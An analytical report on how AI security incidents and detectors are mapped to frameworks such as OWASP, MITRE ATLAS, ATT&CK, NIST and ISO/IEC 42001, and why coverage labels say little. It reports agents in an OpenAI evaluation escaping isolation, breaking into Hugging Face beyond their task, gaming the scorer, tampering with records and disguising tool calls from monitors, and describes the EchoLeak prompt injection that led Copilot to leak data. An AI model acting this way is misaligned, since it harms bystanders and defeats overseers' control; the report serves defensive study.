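The bookkeeper's case is invented, so its details fit the labels better than those of a real case would. EchoLeak is a similar real case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that would have let an outsider extract a company's data by emailing the company. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and no outsider had hijacked them or ordered the attack.

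### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into four parts: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, Copilot's tendency to follow instructions in text it retrieves, and a way for information to get out. In a controlled test, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and put it into a request that the attacker could observe, without the user having to click on anything.

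Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here means only that companies were using the affected product.

| Entry | Version | Fit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Good | The leak |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Good | How the attacker caused the leak |
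| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Good | What the attacker gained |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | ATLAS, July 2026 | Good | Everything after the model followed the instruction |
| LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | ATLAS, July 2026 | Good | The email that started it |
| Exfiltration (TA0010) | ATT&CK version 20 | Partial | That text in an email worked as an order |
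| Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) | NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | Good | Whether the attacker wanted data, disruption or something else |
| Measure 2.7, on evaluating security | AI RMF 1.0 | Doesn't classify attacks | The whole event |
| AI system operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Relevant to the organisation, not the attack | Which events to monitor |
| Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Doubtful | Flaws that nobody is known to have exploited |

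ASI01 clearly applies because Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as their example of it. LLM01, AML.T0051.001 and NISTAML.015 describe much the same thing, an outsider's text redirecting the assistant. LLM02 and AML.T0057 describe the leak that followed. A detector that scans only incoming mail can't confirm that leak.

ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic correctly describes data leaving the company, but a security team can only use the tactic if the team can see the data leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. In ShadowLeak, the AI service itself sent the request containing the stolen data, so the request might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers, and even good exfiltration rules on every laptop could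 have missed the theft.

The official record, which the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reproduces in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies the flaw under an older label, CWE-77 (command injection). The label comes from MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. Programmers know how to fix ordinary command injection, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix. The CWE-77 label is familiar to developers, but it may wrongly lead them to expect a permanent fix. Microsoft closed this route out of Copilot, but that doesn't mean Copilot can now reliably tell instructions from data.

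None of the entries in the table shows how serious the flaw was. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, although both describe an attack over the network that needs no privileges and no user action.

Copying labels from a general crosswalk would have added wrong ones to EchoLeak. The unofficial *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* has a row for attacks through documents and files that lists LLM01, ASI01 and AML.T0051.001, which all suit EchoLeak. The row also lists ATT&CK's Phishing (T1566) and OWASP's Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09), but both involve deceiving a person, and EchoLeak manipulated only the model. This isn't exactly an error in the crosswalk, because the row covers a whole family of attacks.

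The ISO/IEC 42001 entries are harder to judge from outside. It's debatable whether a flaw with no known victims is an incident under A.8.4. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft fixed the service centrally and customers didn't need to do anything. A customer that follows the standard carefully might therefore still have no entry for EchoLeak in its incident register.

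### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet.

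The isolation failed on 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The agents reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials together with software flaws to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

The test contributed to this. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

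OpenAI also let outside researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

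The accounts differ on motive. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) describe the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing mark on tasks they believed to be impossible. In either case the agents were pursuing a good result on the test they had been given, which matters when choosing a label.

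Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand full transcripts but only six days on OpenAI's premises. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse most of the material. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They didn't check OpenAI's own report or assess the company's safeguards.

| Entry | Version | Fit | What it leaves out |
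|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection (LLM01) | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | Poor | An agent that goes wrong without an attacker |
| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Poor | The same |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Good for the use of exposed credentials | Why the agents used them |
| Rogue Agents (ASI10) | OWASP agentic list, December 2025 | Good | How the agents got in, and what Hugging Face lost |
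| Supply chain compromise (AML.T0010) | ATLAS, July 2026 | Partial | That the target was ordinary software, not a model |
| Valid Accounts (T1078), Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), Exfiltration (TA0010) | ATT&CK version 20 | Good for the intrusion | That the intruders were agents acting without orders |
| No suitable entry | NIST AI 100-2, March 2025 | None | The agents' behaviour |
| Measure 2.7, on evaluating security | AI RMF 1.0 | Doesn't classify attacks | The whole event |
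| AI system operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Relevant to OpenAI's monitoring | When an alert should stop a test |
| Communication of incidents (A.8.4) | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Poor | Victims who don't use the AI system |

Measure 2.7 fits awkwardly because an organisation could cite it for either of two security evaluations. OpenAI was running one of them, ExploitGym, when the intrusion happened, and has since documented the results at length. ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack software, but OpenAI also needed to evaluate whether the environment around the test would stay secure.

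### Whether the agents were "rogue"

Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI10 as covering "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". The Hugging Face incident has all three. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were clearly interested in tampering with their own records. This tampering counts as concealment even though, in the cases they saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

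Whether ASI10 covers the OpenAI incident depends on which vendor's summary is used. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". No one had taken over OpenAI's agents, and Fortune reports OpenAI's view that they had no malicious intent, so on a strict reading of that summary the incident would fall outside the entry. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes agents that depart from policy through misalignment or drift, which easily covers the incident.

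A product built on the narrower summary might check only for signs that somebody has taken control of an agent. One built on the broader summary would have to detect an agent exceeding its task for any reason, which is considerably harder. Both could be labeled ASI10, so a buyer should ask which summary the vendor tested against.

ASI10 also covers events as different as the Replit agent deleting a live database and hundreds of agents breaking into another company. Cascading Failures (ASI08) captures some of what was distinctive about the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour spread. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

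Nobody had forged or altered the agents' messages, so Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) is only a superficial match. The problem was that the agents were communicating at all, which OpenAI had never intended.

### What each framework assumes about the attacker

NIST's taxonomy requires someone who attacks the AI system, so indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) fits this incident poorly. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the behaviour, but the senders weren't attacking the readers, and the readers joined knowing that the activity was out of scope. If NISTAML.015 covered this, it would cover almost any case in which one agent persuades another to do something wrong. The badly specified goals in NIST's request for information are a much closer match, but they have no NISTAML identifier.

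ATLAS's entries are also written for deliberate attacks, whether those attacks target AI or use it. Deepwatch, a security company, classified the initial access to Hugging Face as AML.T0010 because a malicious dataset targeted the systems that process uploaded data. That choice is defensible because Hugging Face's business is hosting datasets. However, the dataset exploited the software that read it rather than corrupting a model trained on it, so ATT&CK's entry for attacks on public-facing applications describes the step at least as well.

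ATT&CK is the easiest of the four frameworks to apply to the intrusion, because its techniques describe what an intruder does on a computer, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. *OpenAI / Hugging Face Breach Walkthrough*, an episode of the practitioners' podcast AI Security Ops, maps every phase to ATT&CK and argues that autonomous agents don't invent new techniques. OpenAI reports that its agents found previously unknown software flaws, which is consistent with that argument because exploiting a public-facing application is the same ATT&CK technique whether the flaw is new or old.

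It is hard to record who carried out this campaign, because there was no group behind it in the usual sense. Deepwatch entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent" as the intrusion set, a field that normally names a group of attackers. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* notes that there was no threat actor to name, and that Hugging Face couldn't identify the model until OpenAI came forward. Naming OpenAI as the attacker would suggest an intention it didn't have, though it was responsible for the test.

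The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 don't depend on an attacker, so they apply directly to both incidents, but for the same reason they can't be used to tell the incidents apart. Measure 2.7 and A.6.2.6 appear in both tables, although Copilot was the target of an attack and OpenAI's agents carried one out.

### Alerts before and after the intrusion

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared system. OpenAI took that system offline and fixed several weaknesses, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Incident response leaders hadn't understood the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks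 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Both alerts would count as successes in a test of detection alone. The failures came afterwards, in how people interpreted the alerts and whom they told, which is the part of security that ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to improve. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames governance, while OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that alignment failed as much as security did. These explanations are compatible, since better-behaved agents wouldn't have attacked and a better escalation process might have stopped the ones that did. Whether OpenAI's handling of the alerts would count as a nonconformity depends on what its own procedures required.

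On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, an ordinary cybersecurity tool detected unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI. The responders at first saw no link with Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in three days earlier. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and published its first account on 21 July. A.8.4 wouldn't have required any of this, because Hugging Face was a bystander to the test and not a user of the AI system.

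OpenAI has since run records of the incident through "auto-review", its detector that uses a second model to check an agent's riskier tool calls. In preliminary experiments, the detector would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is more useful to a buyer than any label in the table because it concerns a particular detector and real attacks. But OpenAI was testing its own product on runs it already knew were harmful. To judge the detector, a buyer would need its false-positive rate on ordinary work and its recall on attacks OpenAI hadn't seen.

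The records that such a detector reads may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had disguised some of their tool calls, mostly in small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two reports may refer to different logs; if they don't, they are hard to reconcile. Until somebody settles this, the logs are weaker evidence for an auditor checking A.6.2.8.

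### Why matching labels don't confirm each other

The labels in the tables describe different aspects of an incident. For EchoLeak, LLM02 describes what went wrong, NISTAML.015 describes how it happened, and A.6.2.6 identifies the process under which someone should have been monitoring the system. An investigator would want all three, since none can be reliably inferred from the others.

Several labels of the same kind add much less. LLM01, ASI01, AML.T0051.001 and NISTAML.015 match for EchoLeak because whoever assigns them relies on the same account of the flaw from Aim Labs and Microsoft. If that account were wrong, all four labels would be wrong. The four labels may also reflect a single judgement, since a vendor can choose LLM01 and look up the rest in the mappings that OWASP publishes with its list.

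The Hugging Face incident has no NISTAML identifier because it falls outside that taxonomy's scope, which is no reason to doubt that ASI10 fits. But the missing identifier does matter to someone choosing a detector. A product that scans incoming text for an outsider's instructions could accurately be described as covering every prompt injection label in the EchoLeak table, yet it would have had little to detect among OpenAI's agents, because their instructions came from OpenAI and their messages came from each other.

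## How a detector is mapped to several frameworks

Most product labels start with a few decisions about one detection rule, and published tables supply the rest. Each step usually replaces a description with a broader one, so the last label may give very little information about what the software does.

### From a rule to an ISO control

Suppose a vendor sells the bookkeeper's firm a rule that flags any email containing text in the same colour as its background. The rule could get its labels in five steps.

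| Step | Who decides | Result | What the result no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the rule | A detection engineer | Flag text that matches its background | Attacks that hide text in other ways |
| 2. Name the behaviour | The vendor's researcher | "Hidden instructions in email" | The condition about colour |
| 3. Match it to a technique | The researcher or a threat analyst | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | That the rule reads only email |
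| 4. Link the technique to a risk | The product team, or whoever wrote its look-up table | Prompt Injection (LLM01:2026) | Whether the injection is direct or indirect |
| 5. Follow a crosswalk | The crosswalk's author | AI system operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | That the label began with an attack |

Only the first decision affects what the software catches. If the detector is a trained model, the training examples replace the rule, and the engineer may not know exactly which patterns the model responds to.

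The rule finds matching colours, and in step 2 the researcher infers that somebody wanted to hide an instruction. That inference is sometimes wrong, since a newsletter may hide its preview text in the same way. The new name is also too broad, because it covers instructions encoded in Base64, which the rule can't recognise.

In step 3, the researcher compares that name with the definitions in a catalogue such as ATLAS. Two careful people can choose different techniques for the same rule.

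Step 4 links a method to a risk, and the reason for the link isn't always obvious. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) matches ATLAS techniques to an older OWASP list for LLM applications. It pairs the extraction of a model's hidden instructions with Insecure Output Handling, a risk that arises when other software trusts the model's output, but its table doesn't explain how the two are related. Some techniques have no suitable risk. *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 and finds substantial but uneven agreement. OWASP's categories don't capture attackers' preparation, for example.

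Whoever writes the crosswalk in step 5 has probably never seen the detector and works from the wording of two frameworks. Matching them is difficult because frameworks divide security work into pieces of different sizes. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) notes that one requirement from an OWASP verification standard can match part of a NIST task, a safeguard from another list and the fix for several software weaknesses. Some organisations now leave the matching to LLMs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that an LLM can produce a complete mapping in minutes, with a plausible reason for every link, but that there is no authoritative mapping to check it against.

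### What a link can mean

NIST IR 8477, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), provides terms for stating how two entries in a mapping are related. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan observe that many existing mappings leave this out. If a table links some standard's "Identity Governance" control to AC-2, NIST's control for account management, the two might be equivalent, one might be a prerequisite for the other, or they might merely overlap. A reader has to study both documents to find out, so the table saves only a little time.

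They describe four styles of mapping.

| Style | What a link records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Only that two entries are related | LLM01 and A.6.2.6 |
| Supportive | How one entry helps to achieve another | Scanning email for hidden instructions helps to achieve SI-4, System Monitoring |
| Set theory | How far the content of two entries overlaps | Indirect prompt injection is a subset of prompt injection |
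| Structural | A parent and child in a hierarchy | AML.T0051 and its sub-technique AML.T0051.001 |

The supportive style lets the author add one of three properties. "Example of" means that the first entry is one way of achieving the second, "integral to" means that the second is impossible without the first, and "precedes" means that the first must come before the second. A detector would normally be an "example of" SI-4, since a firm can monitor its systems in other ways. A vendor that chose "integral to" would be claiming that customers can't achieve SI-4 without its kind of product.

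The set theory style has five relations:

- **Equal:** the two entries have the same content, though perhaps in different words.
- **Subset of:** the second entry contains everything in the first, and more.
- **Superset of:** the first entry contains everything in the second, and more.
- **Intersects with:** the entries overlap, but each has content that the other lacks. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data are related in this way, because some injections leak nothing and some leaks involve no injection.
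- **No relationship:** the entries have nothing in common.

The author must also state whether the comparison is syntactic (about wording), semantic (about meaning) or functional (about the results of carrying out the entries). Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST outcomes that are nearly identical, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The outcomes intersect syntactically, but they are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their documents.

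None of the predefined relations means "detects". Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no ready way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures in NIST's catalogues, and they ask anyone who needs a new relationship style to contact NIST first. A vendor can still use the set relations if both sets consist of attacks, such as those a rule catches and those a technique includes.

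NIST collects mappings through its Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. According to *National OLIR Program* (2024), these references express the relationships between documents in a standard form. Experts submit mappings on NIST templates for the crosswalk, supportive and set theory styles. Because NIST accepts plain crosswalks, a mapping can be in the OLIR catalogue without a relationship type. Scarfone and colleagues advise people who write mappings to document who the mapping is for, record a reason for each link and have other experts review a sample. A vendor could do the same for its product labels.

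### Why two overlaps in a row establish nothing

Suppose a detector catches attacks 1, 2 and 3, and a technique consists of attacks 3 and 4. The detector and the technique intersect because they share attack 3 and each includes an attack the other lacks. If the technique also intersects with a risk, the relation between the detector and the risk could still be any of the five.

| Attacks in the risk | Shared with the technique (3, 4) | Relation of the detector (1, 2, 3) to the risk |
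|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | Equal |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | Subset |
| 2, 3 | 3 | Superset |
| 3, 5 | 3 | Intersects |
| 4, 5 | 4 | No relationship |

In the last row, both links are correct, but the detector catches none of the attacks in the risk. The technique includes some attacks that the detector catches and some that belong to the risk, but these are different attacks.

Other chains do support a conclusion. If a detector catches part of a technique, and the whole technique falls within a risk, then the detector catches part of the risk (if D ∩ T ≠ ∅ and T ⊆ R, then D ∩ R ≠ ∅). This applies to the colour rule, since indirect prompt injection is a subset of prompt injection. But it shows only that the rule catches at least one kind of prompt injection, which catching a single white-on-white email would prove.

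The chain can't extend to ISO/IEC 42001 through the same kind of link, because a control such as A.6.2.6 consists of duties, not attacks. The two sets share no members, so the vendor needs a supportive link. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way as B supports C. A detector may help a firm monitor its agent, and monitoring may help the firm satisfy an auditor, but buying the detector won't necessarily satisfy the auditor.

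Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the relationship types, but a program can't restore them afterwards. An expert has to compare the entries again. Even "intersects with" can't be converted automatically into a supportive relation, because it doesn't show what the overlap consists of.

### What two published crosswalks record

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS and frameworks from NIST and ISO. If every vulnerability has an entry for every framework, there are 1,275 combinations, and each may involve several controls. Building this mapping from scratch would take a security team a long time.

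OWASP says the crosswalk helps organisations understand which controls "address" a given risk, but its description doesn't mention relationship types. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes what appears to be an earlier edition, with 41 entries and 20 frameworks, and also presents every file as a list of the controls that "address" a vulnerability. A control might address prompt injection by preventing it, detecting it, limiting the damage or requiring a manager to consider it. Before copying a label, a vendor should check whether the mapping file explains which of these applies.

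The earlier edition came with a web app in which users tick the frameworks they have implemented and see their "coverage gaps" within a minute. Guilherme Junior separates scores based only on ticked boxes from scores backed by the output of testing tools. The highest tier needs such backing for 20 of the 41 entries. He also accepts "compliance report evidence" as backing, and the project generates compliance reports from the crosswalk's own data. If those are the reports he means, a user could validate a score with a report that adds no new evidence.

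The other crosswalk, from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, is on NIST's website, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider. NIST requires a listed crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately but has no equivalent requirement for the other document. It also states that a listing doesn't mean either document comprehensively covers the other.

The crosswalk that NIST hosts has a column for each document but no column for the type of relationship. This matters to a detector's vendor because choosing a different starting point changes the result completely.

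| AI RMF entry | Linked entries in ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.4, on monitoring the system in production | Monitoring and evaluation (9.1); system operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6); event logs (B.6.2.8) |
| Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience | Data for development (B.7.2); roles (B.3.2); alignment with other policies (B.2.3); impact assessment (B.5.2); objectives for responsible development (B.6.1.2) and use (B.9.3); design documentation (B.6.2.3) |

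A vendor that chooses Measure 2.4 for the colour rule gets the ISO controls on monitoring and event logs, which suit a detector. A vendor that chooses Measure 2.7, the obvious entry for a security product, gets seven ISO entries, none of them about monitoring or logs. The two sets of labels don't overlap, although the software is the same. The crosswalk also contains clerical errors. For example, it lists B.2.2 as both "AI policy" and "Customers", so a program that copies the crosswalk may produce labels that make no sense.

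*NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), from the Secure Controls Framework (SCF), links ISO/IEC 42001 to the SCF's own catalogue of controls. It gives a rationale and a relationship for each entry, including "no relationship" where nothing fits. Farinha's curated mappings record a strength and a short reason for each link. He adds that software can check whether a mapping has the right structure, but that this doesn't establish whether each link is correct.

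### Threats that don't fit one entry

Shen and colleagues encountered these problems when they mapped their 38 threats facing systems that use the Model Context Protocol. In a "rug pull", someone offers a harmless tool, waits until users have approved it, and then changes its description or behaviour. The protocol gives the user's software no way to verify that the tool is still the one the user approved.

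Shen and colleagues write that a rug pull falls into several of OWASP's agentic categories, with no precise match. But their table lists it only under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), and they later include it among threats with no OWASP equivalent. These statements could all be defensible if the first is based on any overlap, the second on the best match and the third on the lack of an exact match. Labeling each mapping with a relationship type would have made that clear.

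The table lists some threats under more than one entry. For example, indirect prompt injection through a tool's data appears under both Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) and Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06). A detector for this threat could therefore carry two agentic labels.

Shen and colleagues argue that an analyst could fit a poisoned tool description into ATT&CK only under Supply Chain Compromise (T1195), even though the mechanism is entirely different. The difference matters because a rule that looks for altered software packages could miss a description that its original author wrote to mislead the model. However, they make much the same compromise with OWASP, putting the threat under its two supply chain entries and not under prompt injection. ATLAS's entry for tool poisoning (AML.T0110) is a better match than T1195.

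The paper also compares five security tools with its taxonomy. According to the text, the tools together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but the table lists only ten different ones. None of the tools covers indirect prompt injection.

The tools cover ten of the 38 threats, or 26%. Shen and colleagues' table links those ten threats to six of OWASP's ten agentic risks, so the same tools could be described as covering 60% of the OWASP list.

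### How 3% becomes "10 of 10"

The increase can be much larger. In an invented example, a technique has 20 procedures and a detector catches three of them, or 15%. An OWASP risk spans five techniques of the same size, and the detector catches nothing from the other four, so it catches three of the risk's 100 procedures. The vendor then builds nine more equally narrow detectors, one for each remaining risk, and none of the risks share procedures.

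| What the vendor reports on | Entries with a mapped detection | Procedures caught |
|---|---|---|
| One technique | 1 of 1 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| One OWASP risk | 1 of 1 | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| All ten OWASP risks | 10 of 10 | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

The vendor can truthfully report that it has mapped a detection to every risk on the list. But the product misses 970 of the 1,000 procedures, so a buyer who reads "10 of 10 covered" as the share of attacks detected would be badly wrong.

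The 3% isn't the product's recall either, because attackers don't use all procedures equally often. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use procedure i, and rᵢ is the probability that the product flags such an attack, then

recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

If the product always flags the 30 procedures it recognises, and 60% of real attacks use one of them, its recall is 60%, which may well be worth paying for. But a coverage figure includes neither the p's nor the r's, so a product that scores "10 of 10" could have a recall of 60%, 3% or almost zero.

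In practice, a buyer couldn't even calculate the 3%, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to carry out a prompt injection.

### Why more labels are not more evidence

A security measure can have several labels without being any more effective. RAND, a research organisation, links continuous monitoring for unusual inputs or outputs to four OWASP risks: prompt injection, model denial of service, input manipulation and model skewing. The links may all be reasonable, but they don't show how much unusual input the monitoring would catch.

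The general point is one of probability. Let C be the event that a detector catches the next attack of a certain kind, D the vendor's description of the detector, and L the labels. If somebody works out the labels from the description alone, then

P(C | D, L) = P(C | D)

Suppose a buyer reads that the colour rule flags text that matches its background colour, and estimates a 20% chance that the rule will catch the next malicious email. Learning that the rule is also labelled AML.T0051.001, LLM01 and A.6.2.6 should not change that estimate, because anyone with the same description and tables could have produced those labels.

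This assumes that the labeller knew only the description. A vendor might instead label a detector with a technique only after the detector has caught at least 15 of 20 procedures in a test. A buyer who knows about this policy and trusts the vendor does learn something from the label, but would learn more from the test results, since they are the evidence behind it.

One might also argue that only a confident vendor would risk making a public claim. That would count as evidence if makers of weak detectors were less likely to attach the label. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds that a detector is good by

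P(label | good detector) / P(label | weak detector)

A framework label takes almost no effort to add, and a vendor with a weak detector has at least as much reason to add one as a vendor with a strong detector. If both nearly always add it, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the label hardly changes the odds that the detector is strong.

Labels are more useful to people who haven't read the description. A buyer comparing thirty products can use a prompt injection label to rule out those that only look for malware in attachments. The buyer can also reasonably think a labelled product is more likely to catch a hidden instruction, because the label shows what the product is for. One label provides most of this benefit, so adding NISTAML.015 to a product already marked AML.T0051.001 mainly helps customers who organise their records by NIST's numbers.

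## What technique coverage measures and how consistently labels are applied

Real companies advertise their ATT&CK coverage too, not just the invented vendor whose "10 of 10" amounted to 3% of procedures. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) came closest to directly testing whether coverage measures security. They counted 19 security vendors that had used ATT&CK in their advertising and cited a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used it to judge products they had already installed.

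The study covers endpoint security products, which look for attacks on laptops, servers and other computers. The rules date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the results apply to agent detectors only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because vendors of both kinds of product write detections, label them by technique and count the labels.

### Coverage in real products

Virkud and colleagues compared the labels on the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK. They counted a technique as covered if at least one rule carried its label, and ignored sub-techniques, which the vendors rarely used. They analysed Sigma, a public collection of rules from hundreds of contributors, separately because its quality checks may be less uniform.

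| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered, of 191 | Coverage | Coverage from high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62%, using Sigma's own rating of how critical an alert is |

Only the first rule for a technique affects coverage, which is why Elastic covered almost as many techniques as Splunk with about half as many rules. Carbon Black had 142 rules for T1218, in which an attacker runs malicious code through a trusted Windows program, but T1218 added no more to its coverage than a technique with one rule. In each product, roughly 10% to 13% of techniques had a single rule.

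The last column depends on scores that vendors gave their own rules. A risk score combines the likelihood that an alert is a real attack with the damage the attack could do. One Splunk rule fires whenever somebody uses curl or wget, two common tools for downloading files. It is labeled Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), which is sensible because intruders use these tools to bring in their own software. But administrators use them constantly, and Splunk gives the rule a confidence score of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1. The rule still counts as covering T1105. Similarly, a rule that flagged every email the bookkeeper's agent sent would count as covering exfiltration. It would have perfect recall for theft by email, but the firm would soon switch it off because it would also flag every legitimate email.

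When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules with a high or critical risk score, coverage fell by about half for both Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black has no risk scores, so they filtered its rules by severity, which reflects potential damage but not the chance of a false alarm. Its coverage fell only to 46%. The cut-off for "high" came from a standard scale for software vulnerabilities, and a different cut-off would give different percentages. Low-risk rules can help an analyst who is already investigating an intrusion, but they are weak evidence that the product will alert anyone to it.

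### Techniques that no product covers

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques (28%) had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each of these techniques and agreed on the likely reasons for the gap, sometimes more than one per technique.

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effective way to detect it | 21 | Malware that runs only if it finds itself on the intended target (T1480) |
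| It targets systems other than endpoints | 13 | Taking over cloud servers to use in later attacks (T1584) |
| It depends on which applications the customer uses | 9 | Stealing an application's access token (T1528) |
| MITRE's advice on detection is too vague | 9 | Taking data from a store of configuration settings (T1602) |
| It happens on somebody else's platform | 8 | Researching the victim on social media (T1591) |
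| It shows up only in a chain of events | 4 | Altering a company's cloud servers (T1578) |

Hardware, removable media and human factors accounted for a few more omissions, and the researchers couldn't explain two. The reasons are informed guesses, because the researchers worked from MITRE's text and didn't ask the vendors why they had left these techniques out. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, though, MITRE warns that the suggested detection works badly.

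If the guesses are right, 100% coverage is a bad target. A vendor could reach it only by adding many rules like the one for curl, which would give its customers more false alarms. A gap in coverage may mean that the attack happens where the product can't detect it, as with T1682 in the current ATT&CK.

Together, the three products covered 138 techniques, or 72%. Of the 13 techniques under Impact, the tactic that includes destroying data, 12 were covered by at least one product, but only one was covered by all three. A consultant could use these figures to tell a customer with one product that buying another would close gaps in coverage. Whether the second product would catch more attacks depends on the quality of its rules, which coverage doesn't measure.

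### Different labels for the same behaviour

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors give the same labels to the same threat. They searched the rules for names of malware, criminal groups, attack campaigns and software flaws, and found 37 threats named in the rules of at least two of the three products. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label. The products agreed completely on only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 technique labels (12.5%).

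Some of this disagreement is harmless. The three products' rules for the criminal group FIN7 carried 14 different techniques, with no overlap. But one vendor may have written a rule for FIN7's malware and another for the way it steals data, in which case different labels would be correct. Rules that detect the same behaviour are better evidence of inconsistent labelling.

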